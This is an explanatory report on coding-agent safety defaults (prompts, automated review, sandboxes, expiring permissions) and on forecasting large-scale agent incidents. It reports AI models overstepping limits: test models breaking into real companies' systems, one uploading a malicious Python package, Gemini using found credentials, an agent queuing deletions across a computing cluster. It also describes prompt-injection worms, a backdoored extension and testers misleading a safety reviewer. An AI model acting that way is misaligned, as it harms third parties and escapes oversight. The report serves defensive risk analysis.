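The study's participants also had an easier task than Anthropic's testers. The study took about 11 minutes, so they had little time to get used to the prompts, and more than a third of the actions were ones they might want to refuse. The prompts used plain language, and participants had just answered eight questions about what they would let an assistant do. The testers had to spot one dangerous command in a coding session, sometimes after dozens of harmless ones.

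The unrequested actions were also milder than the testers' commands, which were clearly dangerous, so approving one isn't necessarily a mistake. Some people may have been happy to pay $12 for travel insurance, and every participant with an "ask" rule approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight.

Yan's results are a good reason not to treat "ask" as a cautious default for everything. A product that lets people choose "ask" could show them examples of the prompts they'd get. Yan also suggests learning from repeated decisions. If a user keeps approving messages to one colleague, the product could offer a rule for that colleague alone and still ask about new recipients.

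### Counting the users who turn protection off

One objection to strict defaults is that they drive people to switch protection off. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe this happening at OpenAI, where they work. Frustrated Codex users switched to full access, approved commands they didn't understand, or wrote very broad rules. A sizable minority allowed every command that began with "python".

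A fair comparison of two defaults has to count the users who turn them off. Suppose 1,000 users each encounter one dangerous action, and nothing is stopped for those who have turned protection off. With prompts as the default, a quarter of users turn protection off and the rest are careful enough to stop 96% of dangerous actions, so 720 are stopped. With automated review as the default, only 5% of users turn it off and the classifier stops 90% of dangerous actions for the rest, so 855 are stopped.

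| | Prompts | Automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Users who keep the default | 750 | 950 |
| Dangerous actions stopped | 720 | 855 |
| Dangerous actions that run because the check missed them | 30 | 95 |
| Dangerous actions that run because the user turned protection off | 250 | 50 |
| Total that run | 280 | 145 |

Prompts are better for the people who keep them, but almost twice as many dangerous actions run overall. Prompts would lead to fewer dangerous actions only if fewer than about 11% of users turned them off. This example also assumes that users catch a much higher share of dangerous actions than the testers did. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, prompts would stop only 102 of the 1,000.

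The quarter comes from Claude Code before the change, but it is a share of sessions, not users. Some of those sessions may have run on isolated machines, as Anthropic recommends, where a dangerous action can do little harm. The 5% is a guess, which Anthropic could replace by publishing the share of sessions that started in bypass mode before and after 14 August.

People may also give an agent more work when it interrupts them less. If automated review led everyone in the example to use the agent twice as much, they would encounter 2,000 dangerous actions and 290 would run, slightly more than with prompts. The users might accept that because they also get twice the benefit. Other people whose data the agent could damage would face about the same risk as with prompts, and twice the risk they would face if usage hadn't grown.

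A developer can also make leaving the default less dangerous. In Codex, a user can turn off every approval prompt but keep the sandbox. If the 50 people who turned off automated review kept a sandbox that stopped half of their dangerous actions, the total number of dangerous actions that ran would fall from 145 to 120.

### Protection that doesn't depend on a reviewer

#### Sandboxes

Willison distrusts automated review because an AI model's decisions aren't fully predictable. He wants coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that uses fixed rules to limit their access to files and the network.

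A sandbox can also remove most interruptions. In an internal example from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. Automated review approved 713 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of the 7, so only 3 actions interrupted the user.

OpenAI calls these figures illustrative, and some of the 9,280 actions might not have needed a prompt even without a sandbox. Still, the reviewer had to judge only 7% of the actions, so it had fewer chances to make a mistake.

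A sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it, so a good default also keeps sensitive data out. OpenAI warns that a malicious project can steal anything in the agent's container, including the credentials for Codex itself. The cloud version of Codex can use stored passwords and keys during project setup, but removes them before the agent starts work. A similar default on users' own machines could have helped PocketOS, whose agent found a powerful access key in an unrelated file.

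#### Undo and backups

Being able to undo a mistake reduces its harm, even if nobody predicted it. When a user opens a folder, Codex recommends letting the agent edit it if it has version control, such as Git, and read-only access if it doesn't. The default therefore depends on how easily the user could recover from a mistake, which most people couldn't be expected to work out each time.

Yan suggests that reversible actions start after a short countdown, during which the user can cancel, and that the user can undo them afterward. The countdown is less useful to someone who has left the agent running overnight. Restoring a backup also can't make a leaked file private again, so the ability to undo is a good reason to relax the rules for editing but not for sending data out.

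#### Prompts reserved for irreversible actions

If a product asks for approval only before the few actions that could do lasting harm, users have less chance to get used to the prompts. Cursor can require approval to delete files even in a mode that would otherwise run the command automatically. In Vorwerck's account, one engineer reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and another has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. The students who tried OpenClaw wanted the same kind of check before it sent an email.

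These prompts also need a safe outcome when nobody answers. If Claude Code is about to erase the user's home folder in auto mode or bypass mode, it normally shows a prompt in the terminal and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses such commands immediately. The agent can carry on with other work, and the user doesn't lose anything by being away.

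It is hard to decide what goes on the list. Deleting a home folder obviously belongs there. Visiting a web address can leak a password, but asking before every visit would bring back the constant prompts. Automated review is more useful for actions like this, whose danger depends on the details.

#### Permissions that expire

Access tends to grow because permissions outlast the reasons for them. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes letting users approve an action once, or that type of action for the current session. With either option, someone who allows network access for one job doesn't have to remember to withdraw it.

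Permissions can persist where users don't expect them. When Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, new sessions started without the folder permissions from earlier ones. But old sessions stayed in the app's history and kept their permissions, and the researchers found no way to revoke them within the app. They also reviewed 21 permission systems proposed in research, only six of which clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

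When a permission expires, the user has to answer the same prompt again. If every permission expired daily, people might approve the renewals without reading them. It would make more sense to keep a narrow rule for running tests and have a rule that allows any Python command expire quickly.

Claude Code's auto mode partly solves this by ignoring rules broad enough to let the agent run any program, so the classifier still checks the commands those rules would have allowed. But the rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode, which may be just when the user wants to supervise more closely.

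#### Wider access after relevant evidence

An agent could also start with little access and earn more. After 50 edits in a folder with backups, for example, it might offer to stop asking about edits there.

Widening an agent's default access as it builds a good record with a user could work well for common, reversible actions, where mistakes show up quickly. For rare, serious actions, one user's record would be too short to judge by, but a developer could pool many users' records and test the agent with planted attacks. If the agent did well, the developer would widen the default for everyone doing that kind of work, and narrow it again if a new model did worse.

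### A layered default

For coding agents, the evidence best supports a default that combines the following protections. The agent would work freely in a sandbox that has no network access and no stored passwords. A classifier would check any action that needed access outside the sandbox. The agent would ask the user before a short list of actions, such as messaging other people or deleting something without a backup, and would treat silence as a refusal. Broad permissions would end with the session.

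The evidence is stronger for some of these defaults than for others. An experiment directly supports replacing routine prompts with automated review. The case for a sandbox comes mainly from how it works, since it can stop an action that both the user and the classifier wrongly approve. Expiring permissions seem sensible, but a developer should test whether they reduce access or just add prompts.

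#### Would users become complacent?

Users may stop watching the agent once they know that a classifier is checking it. Research on other kinds of automation gives good reason to expect this.

Users who don't read every prompt carefully might not lose much protection by relying on the classifier instead, since Anthropic's testers caught very few of the commands that it missed. Someone who reads every prompt carefully has more to lose.

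A bigger concern is that users may trust the agent with riskier work. The testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11%, so users would have to encounter about eight times as many dangerous commands before automated review left them worse off. Claude's longer stretches of work don't prove that users are giving it riskier tasks, because most of the extra actions could be harmless. A developer could track whether people let the agent work on live databases or with sensitive files more often after the default changes.

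Developers could at least avoid encouraging false confidence. Anthropic's documentation says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands it shouldn't have. Many users will never read these documents, so a warning would be more useful if it appeared when the agent first connects to a live database.

#### Can one default suit everyone?

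A student's practice project and a hospital's patient records shouldn't have the same protection. The engineers in Vorwerck's account use auto mode for most of their work but make different exceptions. One blocks the most dangerous commands outright, and another switches to manual checks for live systems.

A product can adapt its default to some of these differences. Codex checks whether a folder has version control, and Claude Code starts with permission prompts in organisations that have health privacy settings. Developers could use other signals, such as whether a project contains keys to a live database. Most non-programmers would need a default designed for email and shopping, and the evidence from coding agents is much less relevant to those tasks.

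People who have already chosen a setting should be able to keep it. In *Run mode not respected*, a post on Cursor's user forum, someone who had chosen to approve commands from a list reported that accepting a single command also switched them to automated review, because a box in the prompt was already ticked. This is one person's bug report, and automated review may even have been safer for them, but they didn't know about the change until the agent started running commands without asking. Claude Code sometimes asks users who have set another default whether they want to switch to auto mode, and it leaves their setting alone if they decline.

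## How to forecast large-scale incidents

An agent can look safe to almost everyone who uses it and still cause accidents every day. Suppose a million people each run 20 sessions a week, and each session has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident. About 20 accidents will happen every week. But each user runs only about 1,000 sessions a year, and so has about a 0.1% chance of an accident in that year.

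If one in 1,000 users has an accident each year, about 99% of users would go ten years without one. Someone who knows 50 other users would have only about a 5% chance that any of them has an accident this year. Yet with a million users, a journalist could find four new accidents every working day.

A large-scale incident is an event, or a set of events with one cause, that seriously harms many people or organisations. Twenty separate accidents a week would not qualify, so a forecaster has to estimate how likely it is that a single cause will reach many users.

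### Independent accidents and correlated failures

If the accidents in this example are independent, the weekly total will stay fairly close to 20. It would reach 40 by chance less than once in 300 years.

Correlated failures, in which one cause harms many users at about the same time, can produce the same average number of accidents as independent failures but in a very different pattern. Suppose an agent's only accidents come from bad updates, and each year there is a 1% chance that one harms 100,000 of its million users. The average is still 1,000 accidents a year, and each user's annual risk is still 0.1%. But the accidents all happen in about one year out of 100, when 100,000 people need help from the same banks and hosting companies in the same week.

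Several agents can share a software flaw. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes one, Plugin4Shell, that security researchers disclosed in September 2026. It affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Plugin marketplaces specify which reviewed version of a plugin an agent should install, but the agents never checked that the code they received matched that version. An attacker could use the flaw to run code on someone's machine without the person clicking anything. Dividing work among these four agents would not have protected a user from the flaw.

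Attackers can also compromise software that many users install. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace offered a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours (*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, 2026). The extension collected information about the user's machine and tried to open a hidden connection to it (Arghire, 2026, *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*). Cursor first estimated that up to 5,000 users could have been affected (Maguire, 2026, *Malicious Claude Code Extension Affects Up to 5,000 Cursor Users*). The malicious code was in the extension itself, so reading every permission prompt would probably not have helped.

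A faulty update could do similar damage without an attacker. Automated review is now the default in Claude Code, which may well have made the average session safer, but it also means that many users rely on the same classifier. If an update made the classifier approve a dangerous command that it used to block, all of these users would lose that protection on the same day.

### Why a million clean records can be weak evidence

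If a million people use an agent for a year without an accident, that is strong evidence that independent accidents are rare. The rule of three puts the upper bound on their rate at three per million users per year.

A year without incident across a million users is much weaker evidence about a bad update that would reach everyone than about failures that affect users independently. All the users received the same updates, so together they provide only one year of evidence about that risk. At 95% confidence, one year without a bad update is consistent with an annual chance of up to 95%, and three such years with a chance of up to 63%. OpenClaw has existed for only about a year.

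Developers can learn more from their users' records by releasing updates in stages. If 10,000 people run an update for a day without trouble, it probably won't start deleting files as soon as everyone else installs it. But a day without trouble is weak evidence against a backdoor that stays inactive for a month.

### A simple forecasting model

For independent accidents, a forecaster can multiply five numbers:

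expected annual loss = users × sessions per user × share of sessions with broad access × accidents per broad-access session × average loss per accident

The example below is invented, and leaves out accidents in sessions with narrower access.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 3 million |
| Sessions per user | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share with broad access | 20% | 40% |
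| Accidents per million broad-access sessions | 5 | 1 |
| Average loss per accident | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| **Accidents** | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| **Total loss** | $5 million | $18 million |
| **One user's annual risk** | 0.1% | 0.06% |

Broad-access sessions became five times safer, and the average user's annual risk fell by 40%. But the number of sessions rose from 200 million to 1.8 billion, so accidents rose by 80%. The total loss more than tripled because people also gave the agent work in which mistakes cost more.

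Doubling any of the five numbers doubles the forecast, so the least certain number adds the most uncertainty. A company knows how many users and sessions it has, but it may not know the accident rate within a factor of ten. If the rate in the second year could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per million, the number of accidents could range from 180 to 18,000.

Correlated failures need a separate calculation. Suppose there is a 5% chance in the second year that one failure harms 10% of the 3 million users. That adds an average of 15,000 accidents, more than eight times the number of independent ones, although in 95% of such years it adds none. If the failure reached only 5,000 people, Cursor's first estimate for the poisoned extension, it would add an average of 250. The forecast total therefore depends heavily on how far a single failure could spread, which records of ordinary accidents contain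 very little information about.

### When the hazard grows

The chance of a large-scale incident may also change from year to year. Suppose it is 5% a year now and doubles every year, because people run more agents and connect them to more important systems. If *r* is the starting rate and *T* the number of years, the chance of at least one incident is

1 − exp(−r × (2^T − 1) / ln 2).

With r = 0.05 and T = 3, the three-year chance is about 40%. If the rate stayed at 5%, the chance would be 14%. The formula assumes that the rate rises smoothly, reaching 40% a year at the end of the third year. If the rate instead jumped once a year, from 5% to 10% to 20%, the three-year chance would be 32%.

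| How the 5% rate changes | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 4% | 6% | 7% |
| Stays the same | 5% | 14% | 22% |
| Doubles every two years | 6% | 23% | 49% |
| Doubles every year | 7% | 40% | 89% |
| Doubles every six months | 10% | 90% | Almost 100% |

Growth makes little difference in the first year, and the starting rate matters more. With yearly doubling, starting at 10% instead of 5% would raise the one-year chance from 7% to 13% and the three-year chance from 40% to 64%. Starting at 5% but doubling every six months would raise the three-year chance to 90%. The current rate is therefore the most important thing to estimate when forecasting the next few months, but the trend matters more when forecasting 2029.

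The 40% and 14% forecasts rest on different assumptions about whether protection improves as fast as use grows. If each year use doubles and better defences halve the risk per session, the yearly rate of incidents stays the same. Use also can't keep doubling for long, because products eventually run out of new users. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for actuaries, reports that OpenClaw reached 80,000 GitHub stars within days in late January 2026 and had more than 260,000 by March. By August it had about 370,000, so growth had slowed from more than tripling in about two months to about 40% in five. Stars are a crude measure of use, since anyone can give one without installing the program.

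A quiet year can also mislead a forecaster about the trend. Suppose a forecaster thinks the annual incident rate is equally likely to stay at 5% or to start there and double every year. Their three-year forecast is then about 27%. If a year passes without an incident, they should still give doubling a chance of just over 49%, because a quiet year was almost as likely with a doubling rate (93%) as with a constant one (95%). But if the rate is doubling, it has now reached 10%, so their forecast for the next three years should rise to about 38%.

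### Evidence for the inputs

#### How much people use agents

Exposure, the number of occasions when harm could occur, is the best-measured part of the model. Anthropic reported that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. In a later analysis, it found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week using it.

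Only some of this activity could do lasting harm. Anthropic had Claude grade a sample of 998,481 actions taken by agents using its models through its public API, and Claude judged 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 50 actions a day would take about two irreversible ones in a working week. Claude did not see the customers' wider systems, so it may have misjudged whether some actions could be reversed.

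#### Public counts of accidents

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), published in May 2026 by the data-security company Cyera, is one of the largest counts of incidents involving AI agents. The company collected 7,246 reports from incident databases, the security press and online forums. An AI model sorted the reports, and researchers checked the results and verified 344 cases in which agents had harmed organisations or could have done so. Of these, 188 involved direct harm and no outside attacker. The researchers found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December.

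The rise coincided with the spread of coding agents, which Halamish and Tokarev give as the likely reason. Nobody can calculate a rate from the count without knowing how many sessions could have led to those accidents, so the rise doesn't show that agents became more dangerous. If cases rose tenfold while broad-access sessions rose twentyfold, the risk per session halved.

The figures also have internal problems. The three categories of incident add up to 218, which is neither 188 nor 344, and the post doesn't explain the difference. It lists three separate cases in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a bill of exactly $47,000. The matching amounts may be a coincidence, or the cases may be one story retold with different details. Cyera sells products that protect companies' data from such accidents, so it has a commercial interest in a high number.

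The true number of accidents is probably much higher than any public count. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 65% of respondents reported an incident related to AI agents in the past year. According to The Paypers, a security vendor commissioned the survey in January, and the sample was 418 IT and security professionals. About 272 of them therefore reported an incident, and roughly 95 of those reported financial losses. Cyera found only 27 public cases worldwide over most of the same period. The survey may have used a looser definition of an incident, but that alone can't explain such a large gap.

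Companies may never notice a leaked password, and have good reasons to keep quiet if they do. A deleted customer database is much harder to hide, so public incident counts overstate the share of dramatic, visible accidents and can't show which kinds are most common.

#### Errors in individual records

Some records describe the wrong cause. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with AI-generated text, attributes a leak inside Meta to an agent that acted without approval. Meta's spokesperson, quoted in Futurism's *Panic Stations*, said that the agent had only answered a question and that an engineer had then acted on the answer without checking it. Meta had a reason to blame the engineer, but a forecaster counting only harmful actions by agents would still have to decide whether to include this case.

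Early reports can also overstate a loss. Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that PocketOS's hosting company had restored the data.

People can count the same events differently. Entry 1628 in the AI Incident Database covers several break-ins by Anthropic's models and has 16 press reports, so someone could count it as one incident, several or 16. The entry is dated 30 July 2026, when Anthropic announced the break-ins, although they had happened in earlier months. A chart based on such dates would show when companies disclosed incidents rather than when they occurred.

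#### The size of the loss

An average loss may be a poor guide to the worst case. Anthropic reports that its automated review once stopped an agent inside the company from killing processes on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, and that the agent had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of specialised chips. Many of the users in earlier examples had only their own files to lose, so a single session at a company with that much equipment could do more damage than thousands of accidents at home.

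### Break-ins by models under test

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic reported four incidents involving seven test runs. The models had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional target, and their instructions said they had no internet access, but they had been given it by mistake. One model attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 real systems installed it.

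*When AI agents go rogue* (TechTarget, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed a similar break-in on 5 August. In September, Google confirmed three break-ins from May, in which its Gemini model guessed passwords or used credentials it had found in a public code repository. Google says the model stopped each time it identified the company as real (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

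The testers in these cases had told the models to attack something, so the cases don't show how often an ordinary session goes wrong. In Anthropic's tests, they had also removed the safeguards against hacking that released models have, and let each model work for 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. It had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the tests did differ from ordinary use.

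A rate calculated from such tests would be misleading. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the seven harmful runs, or one in 69 million, but nearly all of those transcripts came from settings where a break-in was impossible or very unlikely. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access and turned off their safeguards. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two difficult challenges, as Willison notes, or about one for every six attempts. The two rates differ by a factor of roughly ten million, and neither applies to a person who asks an agent to do a routine task such as tidying a folder.

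The break-ins are more useful as evidence of how bad an accident could be. They show that an agent can keep up an attack for many hours and can misread signs that it is harming someone. Anthropic found milder forms of the same recklessness in earlier tests. It also calculated that Claude Code's automated review, a safeguard many ordinary users rely on, would have stopped only two of the three incidents the company studied in depth.

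They are also an example of correlated failure. One company, Irregular, ran the tests for Anthropic, Meta and Google, and an OpenAI model broke into a real website in another of Irregular's tests. Irregular told Sabin that the same security problems caused the incidents at the different labs, so treating the break-ins at four companies as independent warnings largely means counting the same mistake four times.

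The way these cases became public is another reason to distrust incident counts. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that had internet access, so it didn't find its fourth incident until August. According to Willison, Google knew about its three incidents by July and disclosed them after The Wall Street Journal contacted it.

### Whether small accidents predict large ones

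Forecasters would like to estimate the number of large accidents from the number of small ones, which are much easier to count. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for each workplace accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would also prevent serious ones.

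Critics dispute both the numbers and the conclusion. The safety engineer Fred Manuele pointed out that nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's records are no longer available. Large accidents can also have different causes from small ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had taken falling injury rates at its US refineries as a sign that its processes were safe. Those rates fell because fewer people were slipping or cutting their hands, which had little to do with the risk of an explosion.

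A weaker version of the idea has better evidence. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore studied more than 25,000 American mining sites and found that those with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death later. This is a good reason not to ignore small accidents altogether, though it doesn't establish a fixed ratio or show that preventing any minor injury makes a death less likely.

An agent's small accidents probably predict large ones when both have the same cause. An agent that often deletes the wrong temporary folder may one day delete the wrong database. But the number of wrongly deleted folders is almost useless for predicting whether someone will maliciously tamper with an extension.

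Cyera counted 137 incidents in the category with the greatest immediate impact and 59 in the category with the least. Agents probably don't cause more serious accidents than minor ones. People don't report most of the minor ones, so a ratio of serious to minor incidents taken from public reports would be useless for forecasting.

Even with complete data, estimates of very large losses would be sensitive to small changes in assumptions. Suppose 1,000 accidents a year cost at least $5,000 each. If accidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost, one costing at least $1 billion should happen about every 200 years. If they become only five times rarer, one should happen about every five years. A forecaster would need data on many accidents of very different sizes to tell these two patterns apart, and neither pattern accounts for a new kind of failure.

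A developer could test whether the triangle holds for agents by comparing versions of its product. It would count small unwanted deletions in the first month after each release, then check whether the versions with more of them later caused a larger number of serious deletions. It should test leaks separately, since the triangle might hold for one type of accident but not the other.

### Public forecasts and how they stand

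In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) predicted a "Challenger disaster" in coding agent security within a year. He said that many people, himself included, let agents do almost anything on their computers and feel reassured each time nothing goes wrong. The worst version he could imagine was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It would use prompt injection to take over people's agents, then add itself to the software packages those people publish.

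By early December 2026 nothing had clearly fulfilled this forecast, though parts of it had nearly come true. In September, The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026) described an attacker who took over an active AI coding session and used stolen credentials to spread a worm. In October the same worm turned up in a public package, where it could collect passwords and republish itself, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026). The first case needed a human attacker to hijack the session, and neither became a disaster on the scale of Challenger.

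Willison revisited his January predictions on a podcast in July, but he didn't give a verdict on this one in his note about the episode. He had set no threshold for damage, so people could reasonably disagree about whether an incident fulfilled the prediction. He also admitted that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and that he had been wrong each time. That record is weaker evidence against the risk than it seems, because even if the chance in any six months were 20%, five misses in a row would happen about a third of the time.

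Forecasting platforms set clearer conditions. On Manifold, people bet play money on questions such as *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?*, which counts only damage done by the company's own agent, not attacks by hackers. Another Manifold question covers any AI system that escapes control and causes enough damage to qualify. A third, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, has deadlines in several years, and Metaculus covers malfunctions before 2032.

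| What would have to happen | When forecast | Chance given | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent does over $1 billion of damage to a company worth over $10 billion in 2026 | Spring 2026 | 21% | Under four weeks left |
| An AI system out of control does over $100 million of damage in 2026 | Spring 2026 | 22% | Under four weeks left |
| An AI incident causes $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths by the end of 2026 | Autumn 2025 | 25% | Under four weeks left |
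| The same by the end of 2030 | Autumn 2025 | 71% | Four years left |
| An AI malfunction causes 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032 | October 2025 | 80% | Five years left |

None of the year's best-known agent accidents has a published loss near $100 million, so the first two questions will probably resolve as "no". That would be only mild evidence that the 21% and 22% forecasts were too high, since events with those chances fail to happen nearly four times out of five.

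The two figures are also hard to reconcile. Almost anything that met the $1 billion condition would also meet the $100 million one, so the smaller loss should be clearly more likely. The first question had only 7 traders and the second 23, and the mismatch can easily go uncorrected in markets that small.

In autumn 2025, traders' odds on the Manifold question with several deadlines implied a 16% to 27% chance of an incident in each year from 2026 to 2030, if none had happened before then. The yearly chance didn't rise steadily, so traders didn't seem to expect the hazard to double every year. Over the previous few months, the chance of an incident by the end of 2026 had fallen from 34% to 25%, while the chance by the end of 2030 was still 71%. Traders had come to expect the incident later, but they hadn't become more confident that it would never happen.

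The 80% on Metaculus implies a constant rate of about 23% a year. But the questions on both platforms covered every kind of AI, including systems that drive cars or trade shares, so their odds are an upper limit on the risk from agents on people's own computers, which could be much smaller.

An insurer could forecast better than either platform because it would know how many customers made no claim as well as how many did. Its average claim would still be a poor guide to a correlated failure. A useful estimate would separate the yearly cost of ordinary accidents from the most the insurer might have to pay if one flaw affected all its customers at once.

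### Indicators worth tracking

A forecaster can decide in advance which events would change their mind and by how much.

| Indicator | How it should move a forecast |
|---|---|
| More serious accidents per million broad-access sessions | Raise the number of independent accidents in proportion |
| Twice as many broad-access sessions | Double the number of accidents, unless each session has become safer |
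| More users relying on one classifier, model or marketplace | Raise the number of people a correlated failure would harm |
| Faster removal of poisoned packages | Lower the number of people each one reaches |
| A break-in during an ordinary task with safeguards on | Raise the accident rate and the possible loss |
| An attack that passes from agent to agent outside a test | Raise the chance of a large-scale incident sharply |
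| Sandboxes without stored passwords as the usual default | Lower both the accident rate and the possible loss |
| More entries in incident databases | Change little until someone also counts the sessions |

Removal time is one of the easier indicators to measure. If 5,000 people installed the poisoned Claude Code extension at a steady pace over 11 hours, removing it after one hour would have spared about 4,500 of them. Willison reports that scanners took about an hour to take down the package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded. If typical removal times fell from half a day to an hour, a forecaster could reasonably expect poisoned packages to reach far fewer people, although a popular one could still reach thousands.

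An attack that spreads by itself would matter more, because its size depends on how many further agents each hijacked agent infects. If an attacker starts with 100 agents and each hijacked agent infects 0.5 others on average, the attack will reach about 200 agents in total. At a rate of 0.9, it will reach about 1,000. At any rate above 1, it will keep growing until someone stops it or it runs out of agents to infect. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, argues that the ingredients already exist, because one company's agents, running in separate sandboxes, left one another instructions in shared storage and the recipients acted on them. If different people's assistants did the same through email or shared documents, that would be a reason to raise a forecast, even if the first case did no damage.

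For the less dramatic indicators, a forecaster can estimate how much more likely each would be if the hazard were growing than if it were constant. Suppose the person who thinks a constant 5% rate and a doubling one are equally likely learns that serious accidents per session have stopped falling while use has doubled. If they judge this to be four times as likely when the hazard is doubling, they should give doubling an 80% chance, which raises their three-year forecast from 27% to about 34%. If accidents per session had halved instead, and they judged that to be four times as likely with a constant rate, their forecast should fall to about 19%.
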